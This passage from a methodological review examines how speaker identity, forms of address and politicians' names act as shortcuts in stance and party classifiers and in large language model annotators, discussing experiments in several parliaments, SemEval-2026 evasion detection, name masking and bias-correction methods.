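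NER can produce the second and third versions. The fourth needs a list of parliamentary forms of address. It also removes the only clue to the speaker's stance, which is Mr Bloggs's view of the plan.

"My hon. Friend" is a cue to which side of the House a member is on, as well as to their party. The 2010 guide describes it as the usual term for members of the same party, whereas the 2023 rules apply it to anyone on the speaker's side. The difference matters in a coalition, when two parties share a side.

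Classifiers pick up such cues. Abercrombie and Batista-Navarro trained a neural network on the words of the speeches, then shuffled one word's values at a time to see how much its performance dropped. The most important words included "Labour", "Gentleman", "shadow", "Prime" and "Lady". A dictionary of positive and negative words, by contrast, gave speeches for and against a motion almost identical average scores.

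The same form of address can point to opposite votes, depending on who proposed the motion. "My right hon. Friend the Minister" suggests a speaker on the government side, who will probably vote for a government motion and against an opposition one. A classifier trained on both kinds of motion together learns little from the phrase. Abercrombie and Batista-Navarro added information about which side proposed the motion by training separate classifiers for government and opposition motions, and this raised macro-F1 for the vote from 61.2 to 70.8 in the system that did best overall.

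They conclude that the speeches often reveal more about the speaker's party than about the speaker's individual stance. Their classifier's F1 score was higher for rebels (77%) than for loyal members (66%), which seems to contradict this, because a classifier that merely recognised parties should do badly on rebels. But they count anyone who votes for another party's motion as a rebel, even an opposition member whose own party had told them to support another opposition party's motion. Many of these rebels were probably loyal, so the comparison reveals little about real dissent.

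### Ideology or office in Canada

Research on political ideology usually trains a classifier to predict a politician's party from speeches and treats the party as a stand-in for ideology. If forms of address show which side of the House a member sits on, the classifier could learn them while appearing to learn ideology. Hirst, Riabinin and colleagues (2010) suspected in *Text to Ideology or Text to Party Status?* that this had happened in such research.

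The researchers compared two Canadian parliaments in which the main parties had swapped roles. Their first dataset covers 1997 to 2000, when the Liberals governed and the conservative parties were in opposition. From 2006 to 2008, the Conservatives governed and the Liberals were in opposition. The researchers combined each member's speeches from a parliament into one document. They trained support-vector machines, which here weight each word much as logistic regression does, to tell liberals from conservatives. For tests within one parliament, they used five-fold cross-validation, with no member in both the training and test data.

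The figures below are accuracies in per cent for the English text. Question period consists mostly of hostile questions from the opposition to ministers.

| Trained on | Tested on | Question period | Debates | Always choosing the larger group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2000 | 1997–2000 | 96.9 | 83.3 | 65.5 |
| 2006–2008 | 2006–2008 | 88.3 | 72.3 | 55.8 |
| 1997–2000 | 2006–2008 | 43.3 | 44.6 | 55.8 |
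| 2006–2008 | 1997–2000 | 34.5 | 36.2 | 65.5 |

The classifiers look accurate when trained and tested on the same parliament, especially on speeches from question period. When tested on a different parliament, they are wrong more often than right, even though some members sat in both and should have been easier to classify.

The scores don't fully support Hirst and colleagues' prediction that a classifier relying on government status would mistake liberals for conservatives and vice versa. A complete reversal would have lowered the question-period scores to around 10%. The actual scores are close to what a classifier would get by giving every member the label of the larger group in its training data, which is 44.2% in the third row and 34.5% in the fourth. The collapse shows that the cues failed to carry over, but it could have happened either because they became useless or because some reversed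 while others stayed stable.

The words most typical of each party are better evidence of a reversal. In question period, "member", "we", "bloc" and "québécois" were among the ten words most typical of Liberals in the first parliament and of Conservatives in the second. "Prime", as in "Prime Minister", changed from typical of Conservatives to typical of Liberals. Ministers of either party say "the hon. member" when answering a question and "we" when speaking for the government, while the opposition attacks the prime minister.

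Positive emotion words were also typical of the governing party, whether Liberal or Conservative. A classifier using only the frequencies of positive and negative emotion words could identify the party of 80.5% of members from what they said in question period in the first parliament, and 73.1% in the second.

Hirst and colleagues also added the left-wing opposition parties to the data and trained the classifier to separate the government from everyone else. In the first parliament, this put left-wing members in the same group as conservatives, which should confuse a classifier that relies on ideology. Accuracy in question period hardly changed, at 95.6%. In the second parliament, question period accuracy fell from 88.3% to 78.2%, even though the left-wing parties were now grouped with the Liberals, who are closer to them. Accuracy for debates fell by less than two points in both parliaments.

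Some signs of party survived the change of government. The word "Liberals" was typical of conservative members in both parliaments, because they kept naming their opponents. The researchers also trained and tested a classifier on a mixture of both parliaments, using only members who had sat in just one. Its accuracy in question period was 81.7%, compared with 51.9% for always choosing the larger group. This might reflect lasting differences in ideology, but the classifier could also have learned separate topics for each parliament, such as a government department that conservatives attacked in the first one. For members who had sat in both, accuracy was only 66.9%, compared with 64.0% for always choosing the larger group.

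Masking personal names would have done little about this. Only one of the forty entries in the lists of most typical words, ten for each side in each parliament, is a person's name, that of former prime minister Brian Mulroney. The rest include party names, topics and ordinary words such as "why" and "we".

Whether the language of government and opposition is a shortcut depends on the target. If the target is a government bill, this language is legitimate evidence, since governing members support the bill and most attacks come from the opposition. It becomes a shortcut when the target is a lasting policy, such as a carbon tax. A classifier trained while the tax's supporters govern could learn to associate "we" and "the hon. member" with support for it, and would then misclassify both sides after an election that put the tax's opponents in power.

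### Testing speakers who have changed sides

*Analysing Austrian Parliamentary Speeches by Predicting Party Affiliations* (2026) shows the same pattern, using classifiers to estimate which party a speech sounds like. A party's speeches sound more like its coalition partner's when it is in government, and less like those of the governing parties when it is in opposition. The Greens, for example, sounded more like the Social Democrats when both were in opposition than when the Social Democrats governed. The conservative ÖVP appeared to move to the right over time, but it governed throughout the period, so there are no opposition speeches to compare.

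Çöltekin, Kopp and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Power and Ideology Identification in the Parliament*, tried to control for identity when they built a dataset for a public competition. The dataset uses speeches from 29 national and regional parliaments. Competitors had to predict whether a speaker's party is on the left or the right, and whether it is in government or opposition. Touché's *Multilingual Ideology and Power Identification in Parliamentary Debates* (2025) added a third task, placing the party on a scale from populist to pluralist.

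Çöltekin and colleagues replaced party names with a placeholder, because a phrase such as "I am speaking on behalf of" a party reveals the answer. They kept all other names and consider many of the cues these provide legitimate, since a speaker's attitude to something like Brexit may really follow from the speaker's politics or relation to the government.

To discourage classifiers from recognising individuals, they relied mainly on the choice of speeches. They took no more than 20 from any one person. For the left–right task, no speaker appears in both the training and test data. For the government–opposition task, they wanted the same people in both sets but on different sides. A classifier that has only learned to recognise a speaker or party will then give the wrong answer.

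Only three parliaments had enough members who had changed sides to meet that condition fully. In three others, no members had. The macro-F1 scores below, multiplied by 100, are for a logistic regression on short sequences of letters. The validation speeches are a random part of the training data, so their speakers' roles match those the classifier has learned.

| Parliament | Test speakers changed sides | Validation | Test |
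|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | Yes | 68.5 | 65.0 |
| Slovenia | Yes | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| Ukraine | Yes | 59.4 | 45.4 |
| Galicia | No | 74.3 | 70.7 |
| Hungary | No | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| Poland | No | 74.6 | 75.6 |

The three parliaments where nobody changed sides have the higher scores. In Poland a single party governed for the whole period, so a classifier could identify every speaker in power by recognising that party's members, and the test would not reveal that it had done so. The six parliaments also differ in size and polarisation, so the comparison between countries is only suggestive.

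Comparing the two columns within each country is a fairer test, and the results are mixed. The score fell by 14 points in Ukraine and 3.5 in Austria, and rose slightly in Slovenia. Part of the fall in Ukraine is probably due to a difference in class balance, since opposition speeches make up 68.8% of the training data there but only 35.6% of the test data.

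## Interviews with US presidents: a test in which masking did not help

The task in a 2026 competition at SemEval, an annual series of tests for language software, was to judge whether a politician had answered a question. Knowing the speaker should help much less here than in predicting parliamentary votes, where knowing the speaker's party helped a great deal. Sage and Greco took part and compared replacing names with a single [PERSON] token and with consistent placeholders on the same data in *KCLarity at SemEval-2026 Task 6*. Neither method improved the classifier.

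### Clear, ambivalent or no reply

The QEvasion dataset comes from 287 White House interviews with four presidents between 2006 and 2023. Journalists often ask several things at once, so ChatGPT split such questions into parts, and annotators checked the parts and labelled the answer to each one. This produced 3,448 question–answer pairs for training and 308 for a public test set.

A *clear reply* allows only one interpretation, and a *clear non-reply* openly withholds the information, for instance by admitting ignorance. An *ambivalent* reply lies in between, such as saying that the directing was great when asked whether one enjoyed a film. Annotators almost never confused clear replies with clear non-replies (a kappa of 0.97), but they agreed less often when one of the options was "ambivalent" (0.65 to 0.71).

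These labels don't record a stance. A president who firmly supports a bill and one who firmly rejects it both give clear replies, so a change of position would not reverse the link between a name and a label. But the task resembles stance detection towards a person in that the classifier has to compare two texts and may need to recognise the same person in both.

| President | Training pairs | Clear reply | Ambivalent | Clear non-reply |
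|---|---|---|---|---|
| George W. Bush | 714 | 34% | 57% | 9% |
| Barack Obama | 1,010 | 22% | 68% | 10% |
| Donald Trump | 1,325 | 33% | 56% | 12% |
| Joe Biden | 399 | 37% | 52% | 11% |

"Ambivalent" is the most common label for all four presidents, so a classifier given only the speaker's name would always predict it and would have a macro-F1 of about 0.27 on the public test set. The odds of a clear reply are about twice as high for Biden as for Obama, the largest difference between any two of the presidents. That difference might change the prediction in a borderline case, but it is a much weaker cue than the odds of 9 to 1 attached to Minister A.

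Masking names would not hide which president is being interviewed. Interviewers usually say "Mr. President", and the names in the text mostly belong to the people under discussion. A classifier could still recognise the president from the topics or turns of phrase.

### Why names came under suspicion

The dataset's creators had noticed that models did worse on pairs that mention a person, and suspected that the models lacked information about the people named. In their example, a journalist asks whether the Federal Reserve made the right move, and the answer is "I think Bernanke is doing a great job". A model that has not learned that Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve will treat this answer as a change of subject.

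To check, the creators compared the 189 test pairs that contained a person's name with the 128 that did not. (Their test set was slightly larger than the public one.) These are macro-F1 scores for some of the models they trained to predict the three labels directly. Llama 2 is a language model from Meta, with sizes given in billions of parameters.

| Model | Pairs with a name | Pairs without a name |
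|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 0.369 | 0.565 |
| Llama 2, 13B | 0.520 | 0.638 |
| Llama 2, 70B | 0.690 | 0.692 |
| XLNet-base | 0.560 | 0.472 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.592 | 0.392 |

The Llama models fit the explanation well, since the gap shrinks as the model grows and presumably stores more knowledge, but the last two rows don't. RoBERTa-base was slightly more accurate on pairs without names (65.1% against 62.5%), but its macro-F1 on them was far lower, perhaps because it missed most of the few non-replies in that group. Sage and Greco chose RoBERTa-base for their masking experiment, partly to save computing time and partly because the creators had described the effect as strongest in small models. But by the measure they used, this model had shown the opposite pattern.

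Pairs with names may also be harder for other reasons. The annotators agreed somewhat less on them too, although people can presumably identify the chairman of the Federal Reserve more often than a small language model can.

Even if the creators are right that the model lacks a fact about Bernanke, masking is an odd remedy. Replacing "Bernanke" with [PERSON] doesn't supply the fact, and it stops any model that has learned the fact from using it. A role label would turn the answer into "I think the chairman of the Federal Reserve is doing a great job", which any model could connect to the question. Sage and Greco did not try role labels. They hoped masking would make the classifier rely on how the people in the answer relate to those in the question, rather than on what it had memorised about them.

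The dataset's finer labels distinguish an implicit answer from a dodge, but the three-way scheme counts both as "ambivalent". A model that confused the two in the Bernanke example would still get the three-way label right. The masking experiment used only the three labels, so it could not detect this kind of mistake.

### One placeholder or several

Both methods start by finding names with the large English model of spaCy, the software library that Dayanik and Padó used to find names in German articles. For consistent placeholders, the program must also match names that belong to the same person, which it does by comparing their spelling.

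The first three rows below show the researchers' own example. The last two are invented and show what happens when the matching fails.

| Method | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Did John Smith support the proposal? | John said that Mary Johnson was responsible. |
| Single token | Did [PERSON] support the proposal? | [PERSON] said that [PERSON] was responsible. |
| Consistent placeholders | Did [PERSON_1] support the proposal? | [PERSON_1] said that [PERSON_2] was responsible. |
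| "John" not matched | Did [PERSON_1] support the proposal? | [PERSON_2] said that [PERSON_3] was responsible. |
| All three names matched | Did [PERSON_1] support the proposal? | [PERSON_1] said that [PERSON_1] was responsible. |

Consistent placeholders show that the answer concerns the person in the question only if the program links "John" to "John Smith". Otherwise, the question and answer appear to be about different people, and the answer looks more evasive than it is. The same thing happens if spaCy finds "John Smith" but misses "John".

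A rule that is too loose causes the opposite error. "Johnson" begins with "John", so a program that accepted any overlap in spelling would merge John with Mary Johnson. Comparing whole words avoids this, but different people can still share a surname. If a journalist asks about Hillary Clinton and the president talks about "President Clinton", meaning Bill, matching by surname would make a change of subject look like a direct answer.

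In both cases the placeholders are worse than a single [PERSON] token, because they give the classifier false information rather than none. Sage and Greco don't report how often their matching failed. When a stance classifier's target is a person, a failed match would make an attack on the target look like an attack on somebody else.

### Small losses, mostly within the noise

Sage and Greco trained RoBERTa-base three times on each kind of text, changing only the text and the random starting values. The figures are averages across runs on the public test set, with standard deviations.

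| Names | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Unmasked | 0.585 ± 0.013 |
| Single token | 0.570 ± 0.006 |
| Consistent placeholders | 0.566 ± 0.016 |

The loss was 0.015 with a single token (standard error about 0.008) and 0.019 with consistent placeholders (standard error about 0.012). With so few runs, neither loss is clearly different from zero. The single-token result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 0.04 to a gain of about 0.01. The difference of 0.004 between the two kinds of masking is well within the noise, so the experiment doesn't show whether distinguishing between people is worth the extra effort.

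The result is also uncertain because the test set contains only 23 clear non-replies, which determine a third of the macro-F1 score. The researchers' best fine-tuned model labelled roughly 16 answers as non-replies, roughly 12 of them correctly. If it had correctly labelled one more non-reply, its macro-F1 would have risen by about 0.012, so one or two answers could account for the whole loss from masking.

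Input length may also have obscured any effect of masking. RoBERTa processes at most 512 tokens, and in the creators' experiments 144 of 317 test inputs were longer than that. If the sentence that answers the question lies beyond the limit, masking names in the rest makes little difference.

Sage and Greco conclude only that masking brought no clear benefit for this model and setup. They note that they masked only people's names, that automatic name detection and simple matching introduce errors, and that masking might still help with interviews from other sources or speakers. The last point matters most here because the training and public test pairs come from the same 287 transcripts (*SG-UniBuc-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, 2026), so the test covers the same period as the training data. Nobody seems to have checked whether particular names occur more often with particular labels in these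 data. Ranking names by local mutual information, as Murayama and colleagues did for fake news, would show whether masking had any shortcut to remove.

### Keeping each president on one side of the split

Another of Sage and Greco's experiments appears to test whether a classifier depends on the speaker. Normally they set aside a random fifth of the training pairs for validation. Here they instead kept each president's answers together, in either the training part or the validation part. They trained RoBERTa-large on the finer labels and converted its predictions into the three clarity labels.

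Macro-F1 was 0.661 with the random split and 0.624 with the split that separated the presidents. This difference probably does not show how much worse the classifier does on an unfamiliar speaker, because only the training and validation data were separated by president. Both scores come from the same 308 public test pairs, which are drawn from the same interviews as the training data and so presumably include presidents the classifier had already seen.

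Training passed over the data up to 20 times, and the researchers kept the version of the classifier that scored best on the validation pairs. When the presidents were separated, this meant keeping the version that worked best on someone absent from the training part. Sage and Greco therefore attribute the gap mainly to this stricter selection, and say the gap doesn't directly measure how well the classifier handles new speakers.

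Some of the loss could still come from the missing president. Bush accounts for about a fifth of the pairs. If he is the one missing and the test set has a similar mix, the score on his answers would have to fall by roughly 0.18 to cause the whole loss of 0.037. That is possible, but it can't be confirmed from the published scores because the public test set doesn't record which president is speaking. The loss is also less than twice its standard error of about 0.021.

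The two splits also differ in how they handle duplicates. *Prompt-Based Clarity Evaluation and Topic Detection in Political Question Answering* (2026) reports that only 2,061 question–answer pairs remained after deduplication. The duplicates probably arise because each part of a multi-part question is listed with the same original question and answer. A random split can put duplicates on both sides, whereas a split by president keeps them together. A third split that kept whole interviews together but mixed the presidents would show how much the duplicates affect the results.

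A real test would train a classifier on three presidents and test it on the fourth, with and without masking, repeating this until each president had been the test speaker once. But each president's interviews come from a different period, so a new speaker would also bring new topics. Interviews from Trump's second term, which began after the dataset ends, would help separate the effects of speaker and topic, because they combine a familiar speaker with a later period. *PolERo* (2026) is another possible source of test data, with 3,574 examples from Romanian political interviews labelled for clarity and evasion.

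The competition's hidden test set, with 237 new pairs from 43 interviews, doesn't settle the question either. A group of five RoBERTa-large models scored 0.72 on it, compared with an average of 0.661 for single models on the public set. Much of that difference could come from lenient scoring, since a prediction counted as correct if it matched any annotator's label, according to the organisers' report, *SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026). Sage and Greco report no masked results on the hidden set.

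### What the other teams tried

No other team in the competition seems to have tried masking names. Thomas and colleagues' summary of the methods in 30 teams' descriptions includes giving rare labels more weight, generating artificial training examples and combining several models, but not masking. The titles of individual papers also suggest a focus on other methods. *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) concerns artificial training data, for example, and *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) concerns instructions that lead a language model through the task step by step.

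The five best systems for the three-way task all used large language models with elaborate instructions, and the winner reached 0.89. Most fine-tuned RoBERTa-type models scored around 0.75, and the masking experiment used a small model of this weaker type. Masking could hurt a larger model more, because the model could no longer use what it had learned about people such as Bernanke.

Thomas and colleagues suggest that future systems add context, including the speaker's history. That would bring back the problem of outdated facts, because presidents' habits change even within a term. In the QEvasion data, the share of explicit answers fell towards the end of the periods covered for Bush and Biden, and rose towards the end of Trump's first term.

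## Large language models that already know the politicians

A researcher can also label stance without training a classifier, by asking a large language model whether a sentence is for a target, against it or neither. No labelled examples link Minister A to "for", so there is no labelled training set to shuffle or balance. The model can still have the shortcut, because the minister's name appeared in its pre-training data.

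A model that has processed thousands of articles about Baerbock in pre-training will have learned what she usually calls for, because this helps it continue sentences that begin "Baerbock called for". When it later labels a sentence, the name and the wording both affect the answer, much as they did in the calculation with odds. But the researcher can't look up the odds attached to the name or find out which years they come from.

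Cleaning a small training set doesn't remove such an association, because the association isn't in that set. Many of these models also run only on their developers' servers, so users can't switch off individual attention heads. The remaining remedies are to replace the names in the text before the model labels it or to correct the labels afterwards.

### Party labels on identical statements

Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, repeated with LLMs an experiment that Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer ran on people in 2018. The original experiment took 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos, removed everything that revealed the party, and gave each statement a randomly chosen party label or none. For example, "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" might become "We Greens stand for a modern and objective immigration policy". Ten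 coders then judged whether each statement was positive, negative or neutral about immigration.

Vallejo Vera and Driggers gave the same statements and instructions to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B. Each model labelled every statement ten times under each of the five conditions, and the researchers kept the most frequent answer. They fitted a regression that accounts for differences between statements. A positive coefficient means that the party label made the model more likely to rate the statement's stance on immigration as more favourable.

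| Party label | Position | Human coders | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greens | Left | 1.06 | 2.19 |
| SPÖ | Centre-left | 0.00 | 1.03 |
| ÖVP | Centre-right | −0.09 | −0.37 |
| FPÖ | Far right | −0.80 | −2.77 |

Human coders shifted in the same direction as the models, but only for the Greens and the FPÖ. The models also reacted to the two centrist parties, the SPÖ and the ÖVP. The difference between the models and the human coders is clear for the SPÖ but not for the ÖVP, where their coefficients differ by only 0.28 and each has a standard error of 0.15 to 0.20.

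It is harder to say how much more the models shifted than people did. Vallejo Vera and Driggers report that the Green label raised the probability of "positive" by 45.6 percentage points for the models and 22 points for people. These figures are for a statement whose wording is about average for the collection. For the models, the regression estimates that the probability rises from about 14% without a label to 60% with the Green one. A simpler regression, which ignores differences between statements, gives a rise of 13.9 points for the models. The two results are compatible because many statements are so clearly worded that no label changes the answer. The smaller figure is better for estimating how many answers would change across a whole collection, but the researchers give no equivalent for people.

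The party label also affected how well models and people agreed. Krippendorff's alpha between GPT-4o and the human coders was 0.68 for statements labelled SPÖ and 0.37 for those labelled FPÖ. In a comparison of the parties, GPT-4o's labels would therefore be less reliable for the FPÖ than for the SPÖ.

Whether the shift is an error depends on whether the label records what the text expresses or what the speaker believes. The words "modern and objective" express no stance, so the party's name is useful only if the label records the speaker's beliefs. Vallejo Vera and Driggers accept that such cues can make labels more valid if the model's assumptions about a party are correct, but point out that researchers have no practical way to check those assumptions.

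*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) describes experiments by Germani and Spitale in which a model's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85% when the statement had no source and 0% when the prompt attributed it to "a person from China". The model's stated reason was that a Chinese individual would be expected to side with the Chinese government. The experiments measured agreement rather than stance classification, but a stance classifier that let the same assumption override the text would assign dissidents their government's position.

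### Swapping politicians' names

The largest experiments with people's names concern sentiment. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* put the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences from European news and asked seven models for the sentiment towards the person named. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Aya-Expanse-32B, Mistral-7B, Llama 3 (8B and 70B) and Qwen (7B and 72B). The experiments covered six languages and left out any sentence that a new name would make false or ungrammatical, so the correct label never depended on the name.

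They measured how much the answers varied by their entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ

where *p*ₖ is the share of names for which the model gives label *k*. If every name gets the same label, *H* is 0. With logarithms to base 2, it is 0.47 if 90% of the names get one label and 10% another, and 1 if the split is even. The average over all sentences was above zero for every combination of model and language. Left-wing and centrist politicians received more positive labels than right-wing and far-right ones, and the larger Qwen and Llama models showed this more strongly than the smaller ones.

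The same group later ran a larger test in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026), using 984 politicians, sixteen models with downloadable weights and about 1,000 generated sentences for each of four tasks, such as judging leadership or spotting misconduct. For each sentence, they subtracted the average score for all names from each name's score and divided the result by the standard deviation. Donald Trump had the lowest average, −0.87, and Jacinda Ardern, a former prime minister of New Zealand, had the highest, +0.55.

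Most politicians were much closer to zero. The average was 0.040 for the left and centre and −0.052 for the right and far right, a gap of less than a tenth of a standard deviation. These scores don't measure how many labels change, because a name can score far below average on a sentence without changing its label. The pattern also depended on the question, with far-right politicians scoring slightly better than the rest on leadership.

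For the part of this study on stance, the researchers took 593 tweets from P-Stance, a collection labelled for stance towards US politicians. They replaced the politician with a placeholder and had GPT-5.1 remove other identifying details. They then inserted different names and compared each name's score with its score on generated sentences. The correlation in English was 0.90 for Llama 3 70B and 0.86 for the version trained to follow instructions. Names that pulled the labels up or down in generated sentences therefore tended to do the same in real tweets, although a correlation doesn't show by how much.

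None of these experiments tested a model released in 2026. The results give little reason to expect the problem to disappear simply as models improve, because larger models showed stronger effects, and Qwen3 models showed slightly stronger effects than Qwen2.5 models of the same size. Training models to follow instructions weakened the effects but did not change their direction.

### A picture of politicians that goes out of date

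A language model's knowledge of politicians stops at some date, and *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* is one of the few papers in which the effects can be seen. In the study, gpt-oss-20b, a model OpenAI released in 2025, played 791 imaginary people based on descriptions of them. In these roles, it judged 1,075 anonymised posts by the Spanish party leaders. Each post appeared four times, once without an author and once under each leader's name, regardless of who had written it.

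The answers count as +1 for support, 0 for neutral and −1 for rejection. The table shows how much adding a name changed the average. The researchers had asked the model separately where each imaginary person stood politically, and left that answer out of the prompts about the posts.

| Imaginary people | Sánchez (centre-left) | Feijóo (centre-right) | Abascal (radical right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −0.047 | −0.116 | −0.288 |
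| Centre | −0.123 | −0.121 | −0.195 |
| Right | −0.129 | −0.049 | −0.072 |

The model had to say whether a person would support a post, so it could legitimately use the author's name, unlike in stance detection. But the prompt contained nothing about the leaders except their names, so the model's associations with them must have come from its training.

The researchers compared the model's ranking, in which right-wing people prefer Feijóo to Abascal and Abascal to Sánchez, with 48 Spanish opinion polls. Right-wing respondents ranked the leaders in that order in all 28 polls from April 2022 to December 2024, but in only 4 of the 20 since then, because Abascal had caught up with Feijóo or overtaken him. The model's stated knowledge cutoff is June 2024. The researchers note that the match in timing can't prove that the cutoff explains the mismatch, and a ranking of only three leaders is a coarse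 test.

The same would happen to stance labels if a politician changed position after a model's training ended. A researcher can check the dates of the sentences in a 1,000-sentence classifier training set and add newer ones, but usually knows only the final date of a language model's training texts, which may mix several periods. For instance, articles about Olaf Scholz from both before and after Germany's reversal on arms deliveries may have shaped what a model associates with his name.

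### Correcting the model's answers

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection*, leave the text as it is and correct the label. They start by measuring what they call target preference bias, a model's tendency to favour certain stances towards certain people or topics. For each target, they calculate recall separately for each stance and take the standard deviation:

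RStd = √( (1/*K*) Σ (*Rᵢ* − *R̄*)² )

*K* is the number of stance labels, *Rᵢ* is the recall for label *i* and *R̄* is the average recall. If a model finds 90% of the "against" texts about a politician, 60% of the "for" texts and 30% of the neutral ones, the result is 24.5 percentage points. The researchers average this result over all targets. Prompted with a plain description of the task, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 22.6 and Llama 2 70B scored 17.6 on the SemEval tweets.

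On P-Stance, which has only two labels, the measure is half the gap between the two recalls. For GPT-3.5 Turbo it was 0.5 for Joe Biden, 4.8 for Bernie Sanders and 10.9 for Donald Trump. The model's recall was therefore about 22 points higher for one stance towards Trump than for the other. Its overall F1 score was almost the same for Trump (81.7) as for Biden (83.2), so reporting only the F1 score would hide the imbalance.

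The measure doesn't isolate the effect of a name, because nobody swapped the names. Uneven recall can also arise because people express opposition to Trump more plainly than support, or because neutral texts are hard to recognise whatever the target. A model that is equally poor at every stance also looks unbiased. GPT-3.5 Turbo's lowest bias score among the SemEval targets was 5.8, for atheism, where its F1 score was only 27.5.

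Li and colleagues found a correlation of −0.53 between this bias and the F1 score across 97 combinations of method and data. They take this as a reason to expect that reducing bias will improve accuracy. The correlation is weaker support than it seems, because both figures are calculated from the same answers and a very low recall for one stance worsens both. Many of the 97 combinations also share a model or a test set.

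Simply telling the models to judge the text and ignore their own attitude to the target hardly helped. It lowered the bias from 22.6 to 21.9 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 17.6 to 16.4 for Llama 2. Li and colleagues therefore train a second, much smaller model to correct the answers. Their reasoning is that the observed answer combines an unbiased one with a bias:

P(observed) = P(unbiased) × P(bias)

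so that dividing by the bias would recover the unbiased answer. They don't calculate this division. Their method, FACTUAL, works as follows:

1. The large model receives a text, a target and four worked examples, and returns a stance with a written explanation.
2. RoBERTa receives the text together with that stance and explanation, and learns from human labels to predict the correct stance.
3. GPT-3.5 Turbo makes a copy of each training text with different wording and emotion, and renames the target, for example from "Donald Trump" to "45th President of the United States". The label stays the same.
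4. GPT-3.5 Turbo makes another copy with as few changes as possible that expresses the opposite stance, and the label changes accordingly.
5. RoBERTa trains on the originals and both kinds of copy.

Steps 3 and 4 matter because RoBERTa is a classifier trained on a small dataset and could learn new shortcuts from names. For Minister A, with 90 sentences "for" and 10 "against", the reworded copies add another 90 and 10, and the reversed copies add 10 and 90. If the name stays in all of them, the odds that a sentence naming the minister is "for" fall from 9 to 1 to about 1.7 to 1 (190 sentences against 110). Adding only the reversed copies would bring the odds to 1 to 1.

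The results on the SemEval tweets fit this explanation. The figures are the average F1 score across the "for" and "against" classes, multiplied by 100. "New targets" are ones that RoBERTa had no labelled examples for.

| Model | Targets | Uncorrected | Corrected, no copies | Corrected, with copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Known | 73.3 | 70.4 | 76.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | New | 71.5 | 61.4 | 72.5 |
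| Llama 2 70B | Known | 68.0 | 71.6 | 73.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | New | 65.1 | 59.8 | 69.6 |

Without the copies, correction lowered scores on new targets by 10 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 5 for Llama 2, evidently because RoBERTa had learned something that held only for the training targets. With the copies, every score improved, and the measured bias on known targets fell from 13.5 to 7.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 27.6 to 5.5 for Llama 2.

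Some of the gain comes from adding human labels. On VAST, a dataset with thousands of different targets, the correction raised GPT-3.5 Turbo from 70.1 to 80.0, but RoBERTa trained on the same labels without a large model's help reached 73.2. Li and colleagues tested only two models, both from 2023, and a newer model that makes fewer mistakes would leave less to correct.

Correction also requires labelled texts from the period under study. If Minister A has changed position since the coders labelled the texts, RoBERTa will learn to correct towards the old position.

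*Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) supports the use of human labels in a related task, judging the ideology of news articles. Models given only a prompt matched human judgements on the direction in which sentiment affected perceived ideology, but overstated the size of the effect. Fine-tuning on human labels reduced the exaggeration but didn't remove it.

### Replacing names in the text to be labelled

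The 2025 experiment with 1,319 politicians also tested the simplest remedy, which is to replace the names. For each politician, GPT-4 invented a name that suited the person's gender, year of birth and country. With these names, the models' answers varied less, the political pattern largely disappeared, and accuracy rose slightly in most cases. Removing names usually lowers accuracy somewhat when a classifier is tested on real texts from the same period as its training data, but the researchers here had chosen sentences in which the name carried no legitimate information.

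A fictional name still suggests a gender and an origin. Women's names received slightly more positive labels than men's, and Russian and other non-Western names received more negative ones, much as Barriere and Cifuentes found when they swapped ordinary names in a stance model. A plain placeholder would avoid this, but the researchers did not compare placeholders with fictional names.

Replacing a name with another real politician's would be riskier, although name shuffling does this to training data. In the Spanish experiment, a leader's name lowered support by 0.07 to 0.09 when it belonged to the post's real author, and by 0.15 to 0.23 when the attribution was implausible, such as a post defending the government under an opposition leader's name. The two groups contain different posts, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, a model may react to the mismatch between name and content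 as well as to the name itself, and an unknown name creates no such mismatch.

If the target is Donald Trump and a tweet praising him now calls him "Korwin", the question has to use that name too. The model can then no longer use what it learned about Trump's quarrels and rivals, including that praise for Jeb Bush in 2016 probably meant opposition to Trump.

### Names in text embeddings

Names can also distort comparisons between texts. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a model computes for a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers use embeddings to search and group documents. They could also use them to label a new sentence by finding the most similar sentences that people have already labelled. If similarity depends on names, a new sentence about Minister A will match labelled sentences about Minister A, regardless of its meaning.

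Manchanda and Shivaswamy (2025), in *What is in a name?*, illustrate this with three short stories. In the first, Alejandro finds an injured bird and feeds it. The second tells the same story about Jelani in slightly different words. In the third, Alejandro tracks down the injured bird and eats it. Of 19 embedding models, 18 rated the two Alejandro stories as more similar than the two in which the bird is fed. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, for example, gave the Alejandro pair a similarity of 0.81 and the feeding pair 0.74.

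Shared wording may contribute to the similarity, since both Alejandro stories contain "the injured bird". A test with ten sets of three texts controls for this. In each set, the second text had the same meaning as the first but different names, and the third had the same names but a different meaning. The researchers calculated how often a pair with the same meaning got a higher similarity than a pair with different meanings. Guessing would score 0.5, and the 14 models tested scored between 0.07 and 0.71. When all the texts in a set had the same names, the scores rose to between 0.92 and 1.00, so the names had caused nearly all of the errors.

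To remedy this, Manchanda and Shivaswamy had Gemini or Claude 3.5 Sonnet delete the names before they computed the embeddings. In early trials, they had found language models more accurate at this than named-entity recognition (NER). Scores rose to between 0.94 and 1.00. The test was close to the best possible case for anonymisation, because the names were misleading in every set.

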